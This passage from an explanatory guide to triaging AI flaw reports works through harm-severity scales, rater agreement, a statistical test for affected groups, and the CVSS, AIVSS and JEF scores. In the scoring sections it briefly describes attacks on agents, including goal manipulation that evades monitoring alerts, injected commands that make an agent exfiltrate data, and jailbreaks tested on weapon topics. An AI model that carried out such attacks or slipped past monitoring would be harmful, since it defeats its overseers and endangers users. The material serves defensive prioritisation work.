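The level names can mislead a triage team. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published numerical thresholds for a closely related five-level scale used by experts to forecast AI harms up to 2030. On that scale, severe injuries without deaths are "minor", a single death is "substantial", the middle level, and "catastrophic" starts above a million deaths. These thresholds suit a scale that must extend to human extinction, but a triage team that copied them would record a child's permanent injury as minor.

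Other versions rate the same events as more severe. Gomez and colleagues summarise MIT's levels in words and give death as an example of catastrophic harm. CSET's earlier scale, still visible in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, rates the deaths of a small number of people as "severe". It rates near misses the same way, so a child who narrowly escaped fatal poisoning would count the same as one who died.

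Levels in different categories are not equivalent either. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the tracker's severity scale, explicitly makes no claim that they are. FutureTech's version rates both mass casualties and a privacy breach affecting more than a million people as "severe". FutureTech nevertheless told its experts to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible. A triage team that follows this rule should first rewrite the levels so that it would treat a "severe" privacy breach and a "severe" injury with the same urgency.

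None of this adjusts for how vulnerable the affected people are. Gomez and colleagues propose a modifier that does, noting that a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. For the dosing flaw, the modifier would be redundant if a paediatrician had already judged what the dose does to a small child.

### How far raters agree

In a pilot study, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in each of the ten original harm categories. The study measured their agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

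κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the number of times one reviewer chose level i and the other chose level j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. The reviewers scored 0.31, which MIT describes as only "fair". This means their squared disagreements were 69% as large as expected by chance.

Several of the eight AI models in the study matched or exceeded 0.31 without changes to their instructions, but this does not show that they rate severity as well as an expert. MIT compared each model with the labels the two reviewers agreed on after discussion, whereas it compared the reviewers with each other using their labels from before discussion. Each reviewer would probably also have agreed more with the joint labels than with the other reviewer.

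Self-consistency across the five classification tasks ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 was nonetheless among the models that most clearly beat the human score on harm severity. A triage team that uses a model to rate harm should run it more than once, though consistent ratings can still be wrong.

Annotators disagree most about harm that is hard to observe. Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm, and identified death most consistently. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and reasonable people could differ over whether the fans or the referee suffered harm. In Mylius's spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, and such gaps were more common in qualitative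 categories.

All these raters judged events that had already happened. A triager has less information, so agreement on early reports could well be worse. Asking two people to write out the chain separately would at least show whether they disagree about the parent's behaviour, the medicine or the meaning of "severe". A pharmacist can settle a disagreement about the medicine, but the other two disagreements need different kinds of help.

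### Worst-case thinking and waiting for harm

The case for judging a flaw by its worst outcome is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and the developer would not see it happen. Gomez and colleagues give the example of someone stealing a dangerous model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned. The developer may detect the theft but cannot watch what the thieves do next, so waiting for confirmed harm may leave it too late to act. Gomez and colleagues want immediate escalation unless the developer has confirmed containment. They want the same when a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and when a developer cannot confirm that it can still correct or shut down a system. As precedent, they cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of certain diseases, including smallpox, without first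 assessing its severity.

That approach works because the list is short. If triagers extend it to every flaw, they can argue that bad legal advice, a faulty recipe or a missed calendar reminder could lead to someone's death. If they mark 150 of 200 reports as critical, the team has to choose among those 150 some other way, perhaps by who complains loudest, and the overdose report may wait behind the one about the calendar reminder. Requiring triagers to defend each link in the chain of harm is meant to prevent this, although it will not stop someone determined to argue that everything is urgent.

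Harm seen so far is also a reasonable basis for judging severity. People can check whether an injury happened, and a reporter hoping for a bounty cannot exaggerate it as easily as a prediction. A long record without harm is also real evidence when many people have used the system.

But a lack of reports can be weak evidence that a flaw is harmless. In the worked example, four children a month fall ill. If one family in 20 connects the illness with the assistant and tells the developer, the developer can expect one report every five months. The chance of getting no reports is about 82% in a given month and about 9% over a year. A year without reports is therefore some evidence against harm at this rate, but by then the flaw would have made 48 children ill.

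A new flaw has no record of harm, and an old one may have caused none only by luck. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same flaw leads to a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and an issue if the junction is empty.

A triage record can list observed and predicted harm separately, so that neither replaces the other. The MIT tracker's data from June 2026 similarly include separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, as described in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). The dosing team could write "no child known to be ill" in one field and "possible serious injury after several days of doses, pharmacist to confirm" in another. The pharmacist's answer may take ten minutes, and it could move the flaw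 to the top of the list or well down it.

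## Finding out who is affected

A pharmacist can tell the dosing team what 330 milligrams does to a small child, but the team still has to find out which children are getting the wrong dose and which companies' products are giving it. "Affected stakeholders" are both the people a flaw harms and the people who must do something about it. A triager should list the two groups separately, because the engineers who can fix the assistant may never hear from the family of a child who takes an overdose.

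### Who suffers and who has to act

People affected by an AI system's flaws often never used it, like the child in the dosing case. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of cases in the AI Incident Database, found that users were harmed in only 35% of incidents. Members of the public, such as people walking down a street or crossing a border, were harmed in 39%, and vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap.

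Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, want complaint systems to be open to non-users affected by a product, such as relatives of a ChatGPT user or patients whose doctor uses an AI tool to write notes. Institutions can be harmed too. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, describe changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom.

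Four kinds of organisation may have to act:

- the developer of the model
- companies that have built products on it
- other developers whose models have the same flaw
- public authorities, where the law requires a report or the public needs a warning

Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems or general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A California law, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. No other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI. The dosing flaw would fall outside both US laws. Whether it had to be reported in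 the EU would depend on how the law classifies the product or model and whether a serious incident had occurred.

### Harm to individuals and harm to society

The experts who asked for FLARE-AI's severity rating to be split were worried about flaws that look minor for each person but become severe at scale. Suppose an assistant gives slightly slanted answers about an election, and the slant changes the vote of one user in 1,000. Hardly any user is harmed much, but if 20 million voters ask, the flaw changes 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. A flaw that kills one person a year harms very few people, but severely. On a single scale, a reporter might rate both flaws "moderate", and the triager could not tell from the rating whether to contact a doctor or an election authority.

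The two kinds of harm also leave different evidence. An injured person can complain or sue, but when public information gets worse, there is no particular victim to do so. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved filed with the US securities regulator. The filings omitted the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident in 41% of cases that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society.

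It was 98% for disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suspect that such harms rarely cost the company anything, though they could not observe costs directly. Companies write these filings for investors, so the filings are an imperfect guide to what a safety team knows. But they suggest that a team that starts from its employer's list of business risks will tend to overlook harm to society.

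Complaints will not reveal everyone a flaw affects. Jiao and colleagues point out that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report.

### How an average hides a concentrated harm

A flaw that hits 0.1% of all users may hit 10% of a group that makes up 1% of them. With a million users, 0.1% is 1,000 people. The group has 10,000 members, and if all 1,000 people belong to it, the flaw hits one member in ten. In general,

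rate in the group = overall rate × (group's share of failures ÷ group's share of users)

which here is 0.1% × (100% ÷ 1%) = 10%. The ratio in brackets is the group's relative risk, or how many times more often the flaw hits its members than the average user. In this case it is 100.

In the worked example, parents ask 20,000 relevant questions a month and get 1,000 wrong doses, an error rate of 5%. Suppose 2,000 of the questions are in Spanish, and the assistant gets 41% of those wrong but only 1% of the other 18,000. That makes 820 wrong doses in Spanish and 180 in the rest, so the overall rate is still 5%, even though parents who write in Spanish face a much higher risk than those who write in English.

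The concentration can also change the total harm. The earlier estimate of four sick children a month assumed that one wrong dose in 250 makes a child ill, partly because many parents check the box. If the box is only in English, fewer Spanish-speaking parents may catch the mistake. Suppose one in 100 of their wrong doses leads to illness. Their 820 wrong doses would then make about eight children ill each month, and the other 180 would make about one ill, for a total of nine. The people a flaw affects most often may also be the least able to protect themselves, and a team that estimates separately how often the flaw occurs and how often it causes harm will miss this.

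Even within a single group, high average accuracy can hide a high rate of missed cases. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model correctly classified 89% of patients who had medical support devices and needed an interpreter, but it caught only 37% of those who had the condition it was meant to detect. Its accuracy was still high because most of these patients did not have the condition, and the model correctly classified 96% of those. The figures imply that roughly 120 in every 1,000 patients in the group had the condition, and that the model missed about 75 of them.

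### Finding the group from reports

Nobody can list every affected group in advance, and a parent who gets a wrong dose cannot know whether other parents have the same problem. Counting reports can reveal the pattern. Users quickly noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues warn that a failure confined to a small slice of users may never attract that attention.

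Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical test that looks for such groups as reports arrive. It works like this:

1. Choose the groups to watch. They can overlap, and they need not be demographic. For the dosing flaw, they might be languages, products, or ways of writing "pounds".
2. Find each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have met the problem. This share, μ, is the baseline.
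3. Choose a factor β. The test asks whether the group's share of reports is more than β times its baseline share.
4. After each report, update a running score for every group.
5. Flag a group when its score crosses a threshold.

Dai and colleagues give several ways to calculate the score. In the one they favour, the test places a series of bets that the group is over-represented. Each group starts with a stake W of 1, and each report changes it to

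W × (1 + λ(x − βμ))

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The threshold is the number of groups divided by α, the chance of a false alarm that the team will accept.

Suppose the dosing team watches ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 100. Questions in Spanish are 10% of the total, and the team sets β at 2, so it is testing whether they account for more than 20% of reports. With λ fixed at 0.5, each report from a Spanish-speaking parent multiplies the stake by 1.4, and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports came from the group, the average multiplier would be 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, a fair bet. If 15 of the first 18 reports come from the group, the stake reaches 113 and the test flags it. Three reports are far too few. Even with λ at its maximum,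 they would raise the stake to less than 6. (The published version adjusts λ as it goes.)

The false-alarm guarantee holds because the bet is fair. A gambler who makes fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. With ten groups, the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most 10%. This holds however often the team checks the scores, whereas checking an ordinary significance test more often produces more false alarms.

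### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and took the baselines from vaccination records. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, by 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

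This result is encouraging, but Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for. The test can find who is suffering from a problem only after someone has noticed it.

The second trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having low debt relative to income. No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. With β at 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 reports on average to flag its first group. The flagged groups were harmed more often, with an average relative risk of 1.65 to 1.70. With β at 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. A team should therefore start with a low β and raise it later, which the method allows.

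A quicker version of the test, whose guarantee is only approximate, did badly in a scenario where β was 1.6 and the applicants in the worst financial shape complained most. It raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. The guarantee limits false alarms about whether a group is over-represented among reports, and whether over-representation reflects harm depends on who complains.

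The test also puts small groups at a disadvantage. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, it tends to flag the larger one first.

### When some groups report less than others

A group's over-representation among reports is its relative risk multiplied by its relative tendency to report. If a group reports up to b times as readily as average and is flagged for over-representation of at least β, its relative risk is at least β/b. In an example from Dai and colleagues, b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, so the group's risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average.

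A group that reports too little has no such protection. Suppose one in ten of the other parents who receive a wrong dose reports it, but only one in 200 Spanish-speaking parents does, perhaps because the form is in English. The developer then gets 18 reports a month from the other parents and about four from Spanish-speaking parents. Spanish-speaking parents receive 82% of the wrong doses but send about 19% of the reports. This is below the test's 20% threshold, so the test has at most a 1% chance of ever flagging them, however many reports the developer collects.

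Some people cannot report. Jiao and colleagues found no child's own account in their 1,331 incidents, which all came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. For the dosing flaw, the team can ask the same question in several languages and count the errors instead of relying on complaints. Reports are most useful for suggesting groups that nobody thought to test.

A developer that runs the test can get the baseline (the share of questions in Spanish) from its logs, but it may ignore an unwelcome result. An outside organisation may not know the baseline, though it can bring in the press or a lawyer.

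### Testing whether a flaw transfers

A transferable flaw also appears in other models or in other developers' products. To test for one, the dosing team can ask several other assistants the original questions, recording the version and settings each time. It should also ask the same questions with the weight in kilograms. A model whose doses are wrong only when the weight is in pounds, and wrong by a factor of 2.2, probably makes the same mistake, while one that gives bad doses in both units has a different flaw.

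Each assistant needs the 59 runs worked out earlier for a 5% error rate, so testing five other assistants takes 295 runs. An assistant that shows no errors in its 59 runs may still have an error rate below 5%. For a jailbreak, the tester should also try adapting the wording to each assistant, because a prompt tuned to one model can fail on another that has the same weakness.

Flaws also pass down the supply chain. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and the new version may well keep any flaw that this training does not correct. Fine-tuning can also make a flaw worse. If a health company fine-tunes the model on hospital notes that always give weights in kilograms, the new version may become even more likely to read 33 as kilograms.

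| Where the flaw is | Who else may have it | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's weights | Products that use the model, and versions fine-tuned from it | The model's developer, although holders of downloaded copies must replace them |
| A fine-tuned version | Products built on that version | The company that fine-tuned it |
| A product's instructions, filters or tools | Often nobody else | The product's maker |
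| Training data that several developers used | Models from otherwise unrelated developers | Each developer separately |

The team can locate the flaw by asking the question through the finished product and then directly through the model's programming interface. If the error appears only in the product, the cause is probably in the product's instructions or tools. If it appears in both, the developer should warn the other companies that use the model. A company can protect its own users by adding an instruction to convert pounds first, but this doesn't fix any other product.

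### How FLARE-AI routes a report

Reports are rarely passed along this chain automatically. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. FLARE-AI tries to solve this by producing a machine-readable file and suggesting recipients based on its contents. It suggests the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, and the incident databases for harm that has already happened.

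This routing depends on the reporter knowing which systems have the flaw. A parent who has used one assistant will name only that one, and the software cannot detect that four others have the same flaw. Some researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted were unsure whether to select every affected model or indicate in some other way that the flaw was widespread. The paper leaves flaws that spread through fine-tuning, programming interfaces or shared training data to future work. The tool also does not format reports for particular regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report must still do so itself.

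Sharing a report more widely is riskier when the flaw is an attack, since each extra recipient could leak the method. The dosing error doesn't carry that risk, so the team can tell other developers as soon as it has reproduced the error. It should also write directly to the companies that build on its model, because it has their names and the parent who sent the three transcripts does not.

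## Severity scores for AI vulnerabilities

Every company that receives the dosing team's warning has to prioritize it against the other reports in its queue. For ordinary software flaws, companies usually start with a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST owns and maintains. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. Two newer scores apply the same idea to AI. AIVSS covers flaws in agents, and JEF covers jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

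### What CVSS 4.0 asks

Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) came out on 1 November 2023, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Its base score depends on the answers to eleven questions. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists most of them with their possible answers. Several of the questions are hard to answer about a language model.

| Question | Answers | Difficulty with a language model |
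|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: how close must the attacker get? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical | Little, since people reach hosted models over the internet |
| Attack complexity: must the attacker get past built-in defences? | Low, high | Safety training is arguably a built-in defence, so every jailbreak might count as "high" |
| Attack requirements: does success depend on conditions in the deployment? | None, present | The same attack may work in only one run out of 20 |
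| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high | Little |
| User interaction: must a person other than the attacker take part? | None, passive, active | An agent may do what a person used to do, such as opening the attacker's email |
| Harm to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (three questions) | None, low, high | A false answer may or may not be a loss of integrity |
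| The same three harms to other systems | None, low, high | An agent's tools could belong to either system |

CVSS version 3.1 gave each answer a numerical weight and combined the weights with a formula. For version 4.0, FIRST instead took the roughly 15 million possible sets of answers, including answers to the optional questions, and sorted them into 270 groups. Experts then ranked the groups by severity. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, a calculator finds the right group by reducing the answers to six intermediate results and looking up the combination in a table.

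FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to judge risk. The score describes the worst case on any system that has the flaw, regardless of how many such systems or attacks there are. Optional "Threat" and "Environmental" questions cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. If the scorer leaves them blank, the calculator assumes the worst answers, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. In the expected-harm formula, the base score mostly concerns s, the size of the harm, and leaves out exposure (N).

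In a 2023 survey of 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS, 59% used it to set priorities, but only 55% used its optional scores at work (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random.

The base questions fit the dosing error poorly. The error involves no attacker, so the questions about the attacker don't apply. Nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any data, so a triager could reasonably answer "none" to all six questions about harm, which would give a score of 0. Another triager might call a wrong dose a loss of integrity and get a score in the Medium band. Neither score would reflect what happens to the child. Version 4.0 lets a scorer record danger to human safety, but only outside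 the base score.

*Beyond CVSS*, from the bug-bounty company Intigriti, makes a similar distinction. CVSS suits many AI security findings, such as an agent that leaks private files, because they resemble ordinary software flaws. It suits safety findings poorly because their severity depends on where a company has deployed the model.

### The AIVSS formula

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, built its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on CVSS. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Resilient Cyber, writing after a jailbreak dispute that June, still gave 0.8 as the latest version.

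OWASP reasons that an agent can make an ordinary flaw worse. An attacker who can slip commands into a database query might get data out of a passive reporting tool. If an autonomous agent has the same flaw, it might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds part of the gap between that score and 10. The added part is the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

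AARS = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

Factor_Sum is the total score for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because an attack in plain language is easy to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the company has validated. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place.

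In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results, without triggering monitoring alerts. OWASP scores the factors as follows.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human sign-off | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0 |
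| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive tool use and planning | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Outputs vary widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 |
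| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools, control flow or code | 1 |

The total is 6.5. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS base score of 2.1, so AARS = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the AIVSS score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding, which raises the flaw's severity rating from Low to High.

When most of the score comes from the agent's features, OWASP sensibly advises companies to restrict the agent, for instance by limiting its memory or requiring human approval, rather than focus on the technical flaw.

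But the example also shows how much the score depends on the assessor. The agent has no relevant tools, so its prompts cannot drive tool use, and a strict reader of the rubric would give "language" half a point. The same reader might give self-modification half a point, because the agent's goals drift but it does not rewrite its tools or code. The total would then be 5.5 and the final score 6.3, which is Medium. OWASP also rates CVSS user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to hold a conversation, although that metric covers only people other than the attacker. Rating it "none" would raise both the base score and the final score.

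The formula also pushes most agent flaws towards the top of the scale. With a factor total of 6.5 and the default multipliers, a base score of 0 becomes 6.3, and any base score of 1.8 or more becomes High. OWASP's ten examples have base scores in all four bands, but seven end up Critical and three High. These high scores are not surprising, because the examples are meant to illustrate serious risks.

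Strong mitigation can lower the result below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the baseline risk floor, because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum. In another example, an attacker uses an agent's tools to infect internal systems, and the score rises from 9.4 to 9.9. If the company had strong, validated protections, a factor of 0.67 would reduce the score to 6.6. No flaw behind such protections can score above 6.7, however bad its consequences. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and that it will adjust the value as companies report how well their mitigations work.

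The dosing flaw gets a low AIVSS score. If the triager gives it a CVSS score of 0 and gives the assistant half a point each for language, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, the AIVSS score is 10 × 0.2 × 0.97, or 1.9. If the assistant also programs a family's medicine dispenser without approval, the factor total might rise from 2 to 4 and the score to 3.9. That is still rated Low, although the error now goes straight into the dispenser. OWASP designed AIVSS for security flaws in agents, so a low score for an ordinary mistake is not evidence that the mistake is harmless.

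### The JEF formula for jailbreaks

0din, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, scores a jailbreak by how widely it works and how good its output is. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives this formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects. 0din caps the count at 5 vendors.
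- BM is the share of tested models that it affects, with a cap of 31.
- RT, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works. It is 0 if nobody can adapt the jailbreak to another subject.
- FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the output, taking in detail, correctness and plausibility.

In 0din's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces output of 80% quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

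Measures of breadth account for 70% of the weight in 0din's score. A jailbreak that works on every vendor, model and subject but gives poor output, with a fidelity of 0.2, scores 7.6. One that affects one vendor in five and one model in ten, cannot be adapted, and gives complete output scores 3.65. The first jailbreak would still score 7.0 if its output were worthless, because 0din adds breadth and fidelity rather than multiplying them, which would give a score of 0.

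Whether 7.6 and 3.65 are in the right order depends on who is using the scores. A bounty programme has good reason to pay for a jailbreak that works everywhere, because it points to a weakness shared by the whole industry and somebody may soon improve its output. But a developer whose model has just given complete instructions for a weapon would have good reason to fix the narrow jailbreak first.

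The JEF formula also has no term for how dangerous the subject is. 0din's five standard tests cover methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book. Two narrow jailbreaks with equal reach and fidelity get the same score, even if one reproduces the chapter and the other explains how to turn anthrax into a weapon. JEF is therefore closer to a measure of how powerful a method is than of how severe the flaw is.

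Testers can also raise or lower the score through their choice of models. Adding a few models that rarely refuse increases both BV and BM. 0din partly guards against this by requiring a jailbreak to affect at least one model other than Cohere's Command R and those from xAI and Mistral, which it considers too willing to break content policies. A score also goes out of date when a developer improves a model, so anyone who shares a score should include the test date and the models tested.

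### Whether raters give the same score

A common scale is of little use if two people score the same flaw differently. In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues tested how consistently people score flaws with CVSS 3.1. They split eight common security problems into two sets of four and gave each of their 196 participants one set to score. They focused on three questions that experienced scorers had said caused arguments.

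The "scope" question asked whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. Wunder and colleagues checked this question on five flaws, and participants split about 60% to 40% on each. At that split, two scorers picked at random would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was below 0.1 for every flaw.

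Results on the other two questions were mixed. For a flaw in Google Chrome, 70% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". When asked whether a common type of website attack needs user interaction, 58% answered yes, with a coefficient of 0.02. Visiting the infected page counts as interaction under FIRST's guidance, but participants seemed not to know that.

The scorers were also inconsistent with themselves. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same problems again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

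These figures probably overstate the disagreement over CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked contentious questions. FIRST has also removed "scope" from version 4.0 and replaced it with separate questions about other systems. But earlier studies, which used randomly chosen flaws, found disagreement too. Wunder and colleagues report that in one of them, on version 2, 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from the national database's rating.

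Some participants decided what score they wanted and then chose values that would produce it. One thought a missing safeguard that does no damage by itself deserved a low score, and said they had arbitrarily marked the attack as requiring physical access to lower it. A triager who has to give the dosing error a CVSS score may be tempted to choose values that raise the score.

AIVSS adds ten more judgements to these, and in the goal-manipulation example two half-points are enough to move the flaw into another band. OWASP supports its system with a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked the ten types of risk. They ranked goal manipulation near the top, but OWASP's worked example of it has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, near the bottom, but OWASP's example scores 9.4. The survey therefore gives the formula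 little support, although the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, since a single scenario may not represent its whole category. The survey also doesn't test whether two assessors would score the same flaw alike. The two reviewers in MIT's pilot study, who did a related task, rating the harm in AI incidents, reached a kappa of only 0.31.

### Adding and multiplying ordinal ratings

A more basic objection is that the arithmetic has no clear meaning. "None", "partial" and "full" are ordinal ratings, which give an order but not the distance between levels. AIVSS counts going from no autonomy to partial autonomy, going from partial to full, and gaining a long-term memory as half a point each, but nobody has shown that these steps add equal danger.

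The number assigned to each rating can change which flaw ranks first. Suppose two flaws have the same CVSS score and multipliers. One agent has four factors at "full" and the rest at "none", for a total of 4. The other has nine at "partial" and one at "none", for a total of 4.5, so its flaw ranks higher. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the second agent's total would be 3.6 with the same ratings, and its flaw would rank lower.

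OWASP accepts part of this objection. It tells users not to average scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not equal the gap between 9 and 10, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. But it still treats the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful, because one is Medium and the other High. That boundary is a convention borrowed from CVSS, and assessors who disagree about one factor could easily place the same vulnerability on opposite sides of it.

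CVSS faced the same criticism. Wunder and colleagues cite Spring and colleagues, who objected that its formula had no empirical or theoretical justification. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, responded by comparing the version 3 formula with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS, and found that the formula matched those opinions closely, though not perfectly. On this view, the formula is only a convenient way to reproduce expert judgement, so it doesn't matter that the arithmetic looks odd. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on having made the comparison. The comparison also shows only that the score matches what a group of experts thinks, and those experts could be wrong about the harm.

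Version 4.0 avoids much of the problem because experts ranked groups of answers directly. AIVSS reintroduces it by multiplying and adding to the resulting score. JEF is less exposed because "3 of 5 vendors" is a proportion that anyone can check. Its weights are open to dispute, however, and 0din could defend them only by explaining what it wants to reward.

Defenders can also reply that a rough shared number is better than none. Most CVSS users seem to agree. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% found the scores inconsistent, but 80% still considered CVSS useful, often because customers and colleagues recognise it. Without a common scale, each company would describe the same flaw in its own words, and people might accept the most forceful description.

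The reply works best for flaws whose scores are far apart. If one scores 2 and another 9.5, their order will probably stay the same under a different rater or formula. The reply works poorly when everything in the queue scores between 7 and 10, as OWASP's examples do under AIVSS. A team that sees 9.7 next to 9.3 may treat the difference as meaningful and stop looking for better reasons to choose between the flaws. Sending the individual answers along with the score helps, because the recipient can see which answer to question. One survey participant liked CVSS's questions but disliked its scoring.

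### Microsoft's severity table

Instead of calculating scores, a company can publish a table that assigns a severity to each kind of flaw. Microsoft (2023) added AI to its existing severity guide that August to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports.

Microsoft's table rates flaws mainly by what an attacker gains. If hidden instructions let an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. Tampering with a model's training is Critical if the model's output reaches other users, and Low if it reaches only the attacker. Copying a model ranges from Low to Critical, depending on how confidential the model is. Getting a model to reveal its standing instructions is out of scope. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit,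 and reserves the right to classify anything the table does not cover.

Two triagers are more likely to agree on whether the victim had to click than on whether an agent's opacity is partial or full. But the table makes few distinctions. A flaw that exposes one customer's files can get the same rating as one that exposes a million customers' files, so a triager still has to estimate exposure separately.

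Microsoft's table gives no severity to flaws that only change what a model writes. Microsoft labels them "content-related" and assesses them separately under its responsible AI principles, much as Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme. A security team working from Microsoft's table would find no row for a wrong dose of medicine and might close the report, so the dosing team's warning should also go to whoever handles harmful content, with the pharmacist's opinion attached.

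## Rating the severity of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to judge the severity of one jailbreak within about a day, without a shared scale. They disagreed, and Anthropic's newest public model went offline for almost three weeks. Between late June and November, a think tank, Anthropic and an industry body each proposed a way to rate jailbreaks.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

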